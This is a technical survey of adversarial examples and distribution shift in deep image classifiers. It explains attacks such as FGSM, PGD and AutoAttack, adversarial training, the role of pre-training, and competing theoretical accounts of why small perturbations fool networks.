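# Pre-training and the Robustness of Deep Image Classifiers

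## What are adversarial examples, distribution shift and pre-training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". It is usually a deep neural network, which passes the picture through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. These networks are highly accurate on new pictures from the same source as the training set, but they are fragile in two ways that testing on such pictures does not reveal.

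An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, so slightly that a person can hardly see the change, to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made such examples from photographs that networks had classified correctly. They got AlexNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, to classify a varied set of pictures as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise is far less harmful. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples. The problem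 remains, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network gets wrong.

A network can also fail without an attacker when the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a network trained on photographs may be less accurate on pencil sketches, video frames or objects in odd settings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on seven collections of shifted images as on ImageNet's own validation set. Those seven collections are examples of natural shift because they consist of newly gathered pictures. Synthetic shifts are made by processing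 existing pictures, for instance by adding blur or noise. Methods that help with synthetic shifts often fail to help with natural ones.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) claimed that pre-training makes classifiers more robust. Pre-training means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to the target task. Earlier work had shown that training from scratch, from random weights on the target task alone, often reaches similar accuracy. Hendrycks and his co-authors replied that accuracy was the wrong measure of pre-training's value. They reported large gains on adversarial examples and in the reliability of a model's confidence estimates, among other measures, including adversarial robustness about 10 percentage points above the previous best. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,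 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had listed pre-training among the generic methods that do not much reduce vulnerability to attack. That remark was about ordinary pre-training, whereas the 10-point gain came from pre-training on adversarial examples.

### Images, losses and gradients

To a network, an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, so a 32-by-32 photograph from CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset on which much of the robustness research runs, is a vector $x$ of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The network turns $x$ into one score per class. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as the model's confidence:

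$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class $y$. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss rises as each of a chosen set of numbers increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker instead computes it with respect to the image's 3,072 colour values and changes those to raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone with a copy of the network can find a harmful direction in which to change the image, using about as much computation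 as a training step.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker free to change anything could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and the answer "bus" would then be no error. The test therefore needs a limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of all valid images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

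$$\{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance, and the most common choices are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit on it applies to each value separately. The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a limit on it applies to all the changes combined.

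The most common limit on CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by as much at the same time. A usual $\ell_2$ limit on the same dataset is 0.5, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2 levels each or a single value by 127. A model can therefore resist one kind of attack and fail against the other, so a robustness figure means little without its threat model. For ImageNet's larger images, Croce and Hein use 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 3 for $\ell_2$.

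### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and his co-authors called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving every colour value by the full allowance, up if that raises the loss and down if it does not. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit this would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the image, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for it to work. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, they made an invisible change to an ImageNet photograph that changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. On MNIST, where an allowance of 0.25 leaves the digits easy to read, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images,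 with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Over larger distances the loss surface bends, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and checks the direction again at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It runs as follows:

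1. Pick a random starting image $x^0$ inside the allowed range around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image $x^t$.
3. Move every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed range. For $\ell_\infty$ this just means clipping each value that has gone too far.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

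In one formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

With an allowance of 8, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can rise to at most 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and raising it increases the loss, the first step of 2 takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, and the projection cuts it back to 128. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the picture flip the sign of its gradient.

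Mądry's group also tested whether PGD finds nearly the worst image available or merely a bad one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, so the group conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture was reasonable for their own networks but proved unreliable for many later defences.

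### Adversarial training

If an attack can find the images a network gets wrong, those images can serve as training data. Goodfellow's group did this with FGSM and cut the error of an MNIST network on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

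The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, for each batch of images, PGD attacks the current network, and an ordinary training step then updates the weights using the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 the group used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each within a limit of 8. A popular variant, TRADES, trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when the attacked copy gets a different prediction.

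Adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal pictures, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% for the wide network that Mądry's group used. It also takes more computation. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so $K$ steps add $K$ gradient passes to the single pass that updates the weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pre-trained networks, uses the customary $K = 10$ and estimates that adversarial fine-tuning takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Pre-training is appealing here in large part because many users could share one robust model that took a lot of computation to train.

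Training on one-step FGSM attacks would take much less computation, but it can leave a network with no robustness to stronger attacks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM-trained network kept 61.58% accuracy under strong attack at a limit of 4/255. At 8/255 it kept 0.00%, although its clean accuracy was still 84.89%. Mądry's group had seen the same failure and attributed it to overfitting, because FGSM produces such a narrow set of altered images that the network can learn to handle only those.

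### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that no allowed change can make the classifier get wrong. Nobody can check every allowed change, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The attack may miss changes that would fool the classifier, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

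A gap of ten points is mild. Far larger ones arise from gradient masking, where the gradient stops pointing towards the adversarial examples although the examples are still there. Croce and Hein show how easily it happens with cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and a computer rounds the whole expression to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 is enough to cause this. The highest logit remains the highest, so the model's decisions do not change, but PGD has no direction to follow and the model appears robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind.

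Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same adaptive PGD run on a different loss, built from ratios of logit differences, so that rescaling the logits has no effect, and aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
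- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and changes the image by random search, observing only the model's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety of attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

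AutoAttack's inventors called it a minimum test, and a later case supports this view. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a network that was pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The network combined predictions from several layers and several noisy resolutions of the image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8%, which would have suggested that adversarial training was unnecessary. An attack designed around the network's randomness and its way of combining predictions reduced accuracy to about 11%, measured on 100 test images. High AutoAttack scores are most trustworthy for plain networks without random or hard-to-differentiate parts.

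*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the point but still reports AutoAttack results. The objection matters when robust accuracy is read as the risk to a deployed product, which may have such a detector in front of it. It matters much less when comparing two training methods, since both are tested with the same attack.

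### Pre-training, fine-tuning and linear probing

A pre-trained classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into logits. Pre-training supplies the backbone. The new task has its own classes, so it needs a new final layer, and the main choice is whether to change the backbone too. Full fine-tuning keeps training the backbone along with the new layer on the target task, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer. Full fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and his co-authors preferred linear probes for judging a backbone, because fine-tuning can make up for what pre-training failed to learn and so hide the failure.

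There are several kinds of pre-training. Supervised pre-training uses images that people have labelled, such as ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels. The network might have to work out how far a picture has been rotated, or which patch fills a gap. Another kind uses images paired with captions.

The best-known caption-trained models are the CLIP family, which Radford's group at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

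That skill is enough to classify images without any training on the target task, which is what zero-shot classification means:

1. Put each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. Run the sentences through the text network to get one vector per class. This has to happen only once.
3. Run the image through the image network.
4. Choose the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

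The wording of the prompt matters because ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "crane" alone could mean either. The sentence template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. It did poorly on satellite images and on counting objects. CLIP is "zero-shot" only with respect to the target dataset, since its 400 million training pairs surely include many pictures of cranes. Although CLIP has no trained final layer, FGSM and PGD apply to it unchanged because its similarity scores serve as logits and have gradients.

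### Four ways to combine them

Pre-training and fine-tuning can each use unaltered or adversarial images, which gives four training regimes. The claim that pre-training improves robustness means something different in each regime.

| | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard pre-training** | *Standard–standard.* No attacked images at any stage. The usual and cheapest way to adapt a model. | *Standard–adversarial.* Attacked images from the target task only. Any public backbone will do, but each new task bears the cost of the attacks. |
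| **Adversarial pre-training** | *Adversarial–standard.* Attacked images in pre-training only. New tasks are cheap, but the robustness has to survive ordinary fine-tuning. | *Adversarial–adversarial.* Attacked images at both stages. The most expensive regime overall. |

The 2014 remark that pre-training does little against attacks belongs in the top row of the table, and the adversarial pre-training of Hendrycks and colleagues belongs in the bottom row. Training from scratch, which skips pre-training, and zero-shot CLIP, which skips fine-tuning, are useful reference points outside the table.

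Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested the combinations of standard and adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, along with training from scratch and frozen backbones. Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial pre-training mainly shortened the fine-tuning, though the best single pre-training task also added 3.83 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training from scratch. Their main experiments used the CIFAR-10 training images for both stages, so the result may understate what pre-training on a large outside dataset can add. Comparing a model trained adversarially at both stages with one given standard training at both credits pre-training with a gain that is mostly due to fine-tuning. The fair baseline is a model with the same adversarial training on the target task and no pre-training.

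## Why can a tiny perturbation change a classifier's answer?

More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers still disagree about their cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) acknowledge this disagreement in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and add their own explanation. Proposed causes include the arithmetic inside the network, the images, the amount of data, the size of the network and the way training chooses among possible networks. Several of these explanations can be true at once. The cause matters for pre-training because pre-training can supply missing data but may do nothing about a flaw in how networks learn.

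### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a classifier that multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total, $w^\top x$. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts this score by $w^\top \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, an FGSM step produces the largest possible shift:

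$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i} |w_i| = \epsilon \, \|w\|_1$$

For a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.017, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 388. This is why tiny changes can matter even though random noise of the same size usually does not.

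The argument is exact for linear classifiers. Goodfellow's group trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on normal digits and 99% after an FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A deep network's logits also changed almost linearly as the group gradually increased $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of $\epsilon$. Linearity might also explain why one adversarial image fools several networks. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

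Work on untrained networks gives this view some support. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* describes related proofs in which the change needed is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Ignoring those factors, that is about 2% of $\|x\|$ for a CIFAR image. These networks have seen no data, so adversarial examples can occur without bad training data. A competing argument from high-dimensional geometry holds that almost every image must lie close to any decision boundary. This could explain why adversarial examples are so common, but not why a single gradient step finds them.

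*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear premise directly. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. The paper found that images and their FGSM-perturbed copies lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. It presents this as a refutation, which seems too strong, since a function can have similar slopes across many regions and still behave almost linearly overall. But PGD's advantage over FGSM shows that the changes in slope matter. A larger gap in the linear account is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights whose absolute values add up to so much, when the classes look so different to people.

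### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

One possible reason is that such weights are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, and that networks learn them because training rewards accuracy and nothing else. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

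$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A small example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on a feature that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, so the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40, and accuracy is about 98.7%. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, they can reverse the sign of the second number's average, and accuracy falls to about 8%. A classifier that ignores the second number falls only from 84%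 to 79% under the same attack, but it is less accurate on unperturbed images because the second number is real evidence about the class.

Ilyas and his co-authors tested whether such patterns exist in photographs by relabelling a dataset:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a new class $t$ for each training image, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes.
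3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly, until the classifier answers $t$. On CIFAR-10 the $\ell_2$ limit was 0.5.
4. Label the altered image $t$. To a person, it still shows the original class and the label is simply wrong.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, without any attacks.
6. Test it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should learn nothing useful from them. In fact it did far better than guessing, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish:

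| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved one class along | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, every picture that looks like a dog has the label "frog", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call dogs frogs and do worse than chance. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier instead, those figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations generated with an ordinary network evidently contain class information that those generated with an adversarially trained one mostly lack.

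Ilyas and colleagues describe two critics' replies to their work in a published discussion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which no useful classifier can be learned. Non-robust features are therefore not the only cause of adversarial examples, and Ilyas's group agrees. Gabriel Goh asked whether the alterations might also have nudged the robust features towards the new label, and found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. It cannot explain the shifted-label result, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a "useful, non-robust" feature is too loose, because adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap, but reply that a network relying on such combinations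 could not have passed their test.

They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction. They altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it had to a given training image, and did this for every image in the training set. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 4.5% robust accuracy at that limit, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. So changing only the training data can make a classifier considerably more robust, although producing that data required an adversarially trained network.

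People may not be completely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, cites experiments in which people did better than chance at guessing which label a computer would give an adversarial image. It still accepts that the features are more than noise in one training set, since they help classify new images.

### Too little data

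Even with no hidden patterns in the images, a robust classifier may simply need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model. Each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the data point is

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma g$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise and the class centre $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise is much larger than that in each coordinate, with $\sigma = c\, d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$.

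One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier with weights $w = y x$ scores a new point from the positive class. The useful part of the score is $\theta^\star \cdot \theta^\star = d$. The main error is the inner product of the two points' noise vectors, which has size about $\sigma^2 \sqrt{d} = c^2 d$. This is smaller than $d$ when $c$ is small.

An attacker, however, can lower the score by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, as in the linear argument. With weights learned from one example, most of each weight is noise of typical size $0.8\sigma$, so the attack removes about $0.8\,\epsilon \sigma d$. In high dimensions this exceeds $d$, the useful part of the score. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in each weight by $\sqrt{n}$, and the attack becomes harmless once $n$ is of the order of $\epsilon^2 \sigma^2 = \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$. This sketch agrees with the theorem.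 By the theorem's lower bound, no learning algorithm, whatever its network or optimiser, can have a robust error much below one half with fewer than about $\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d} / \log d$ examples.

As the theory predicts, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 fitted the whole training set even under attack but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images, compared with a clean test accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. MNIST was easier, and Schmidt's group explained this with a second model in which every value is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust in this model, but rounding each value to the nearer extreme removes small changes and brings the requirement back down. A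 rounding step also reduced the data needed on real MNIST digits. The extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on the kind of image, and the square-root rule is not universal.

In the cloud model, averaging enough unaltered examples produces a robust classifier, but deep networks do not become robust from plentiful data alone. Salvatore and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had 76.5% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Enough data is therefore necessary, but training also has to use it in the right way. Ilyas and colleagues say the cloud model cannot explain their relabelling experiment, because adversarial changes in that model would not teach a second classifier anything about the new class. They still think the model is compatible with their own account, because robust training must discard the fragile features, which leaves less information in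 each image and so requires more images.

The proof uses a single fixed change for each class, chosen independently of the classifier, so its lower bound also applies to a bad distribution shift with no attacker.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it. If the constant is small, small changes to an image can never have large effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a network with $p$ parameters. They proved that a network fitting the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should permit must satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

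$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\epsilon$ is how far the squared training error falls below it. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, but with only that many, the constant grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping the constant fixed takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. It assumes that the labels are random and that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function is almost constant over most of the space. A single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then fits all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging gives the bound that $L$ must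 be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with published MNIST experiments, a comparison they call highly speculative. They replaced the 784 pixels with a guess of 15 to 150 effective dimensions, for which the bound requires $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around $2 \times 10^5$ parameters and reached 95% at $3 \times 10^6$. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, 10 to 1,000 times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

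The theorem covers only squared error and $\ell_2$ distance, although *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later extensions to common classification losses. It also requires noisy labels, and its conclusion no longer applies if training stops early, when the error reaches the noise level. Finally, the result depends on its assumption about the data. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound that grows only like $\sqrt{n/p}$, so about $n$ parameters might be enough.

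A smooth fit to the training set need not be a good classifier. Bubeck and Sellke show that $nd$ parameters are nearly the right number by constructing a function that has a small smooth bump of the correct height at each training image and is zero everywhere else. This function fits the training set perfectly but is useless for new images. A large network can therefore fit the data smoothly, but the law does not imply that it will be robust or that training will find the smooth solution.

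### What gradient descent selects

Many different networks fit the same training set, and gradient descent tends towards some of them rather than others even when nothing in the loss asks for it. This tendency is called implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can lead to fragile networks even where robust ones exist. The setting is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly at right angles to each other. In the limit, the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ are a weighted sum of training images:

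$$w_j = v_j \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, y_i \, s_{ij} \, x_i$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight, $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the influence of image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the unit is active on that image and 0 if not.

This formula gives an attacker a good direction, the signed sum of all training images, $u = \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the same for every image. Moving an image along $u$ raises the input of every unit that pushes the output toward the positive class and lowers the input of every unit that pushes it toward the negative class. Moving the image the other way does the reverse. A training image excites a unit mainly through its own term in the sum, because the other images are nearly at right angles to it, whereas a move along $u$ gets a contribution from every image. A comparatively short step can therefore affect the units more than the image's own content does.

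*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to images that form clusters. The trained network classifies new images from those clusters well but is still vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust solutions exist. This result fits the usual combination of high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy better than any explanation based on overfitting does.

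The proofs need conditions that real training does not meet. Photographs are far from being at right angles to each other, modern networks have dozens of layers, and training stops long before the limit. The proofs show that gradient descent can cause the problem, but not how much of the problem it causes in a normal image classifier.

Part of the random initial weights can also survive training and make a classifier more sensitive to small perturbations. In a linear classifier, each gradient step adds a combination of training images to the weights, so any part of the initial weights at right angles to all the training images never changes. With 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, at least 2,072 directions stay as they were. If the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, this leftover alone lets an attacker shift the classifier's score by about 0.63 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, though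 it has no effect on the score of any training image. Making the initial weights ten times smaller reduces the shift to 0.06. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would also slowly remove the leftover. The effect is less clear-cut in deep networks, where it should be largest when training changes the weights only slightly.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a newer candidate explanation. A layer with 500 units could give each of 500 features its own direction, at right angles to the rest. Networks appear to store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines superposition as an arrangement in which activating one feature also activates others to some degree, yet each feature remains usable. The features remain usable because any one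 image contains only a few of them, so the effects of the overlaps seldom add up.

An attacker can make these overlaps add up. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05. Activating each by 0.05, with the right sign, adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the target. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, applied to features inside the network instead of colour values. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that this would explain why adversarial changes look like noise. The attack works through many features that are unrelated to the target except that they share directions with it.

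*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension, and reports that the estimate falls under adversarial training. The estimate is a proxy, because nobody can directly count the features in a trained network. Gorton and Lewis themselves claim only that superposition is at least one causal factor. It is unlikely to be the only one, because the logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, and FGSM still raised its error rate to 99%.

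### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it contains every possible image to which the network gives more than 90% confidence of being a cat. To collect samples from it, they started from random noise and changed the image by gradient steps until the confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy, chiefly with the participation ratio:

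$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10, while the samples from a standard network with 94.8% clean accuracy had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50. Since volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, the researchers call this discrepancy exponential misalignment between machine and human perception. They argue that a set that fills nearly the whole space must come close to every image, so a picture of a dog always has a nearby image that the network calls a cat.

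In their toy model, a class is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the adversarially pre-trained one from Hendrycks and colleagues, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have classes with fewer dimensions and greater distances to them. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some samples that had started as noise were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

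Salvatore's group thinks this counts against the feature account. They argue that the whole set of images assigned to a class shrinks in a robust network, so the network is doing more than ignoring certain fragile patterns.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears. The sampling starts from uniform noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a small change, so the samples remain almost pure noise and their ratio is bound to be high. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain. A network can also have high dimension and still be moderately robust. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 across classes.

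### What the explanations imply for pre-training

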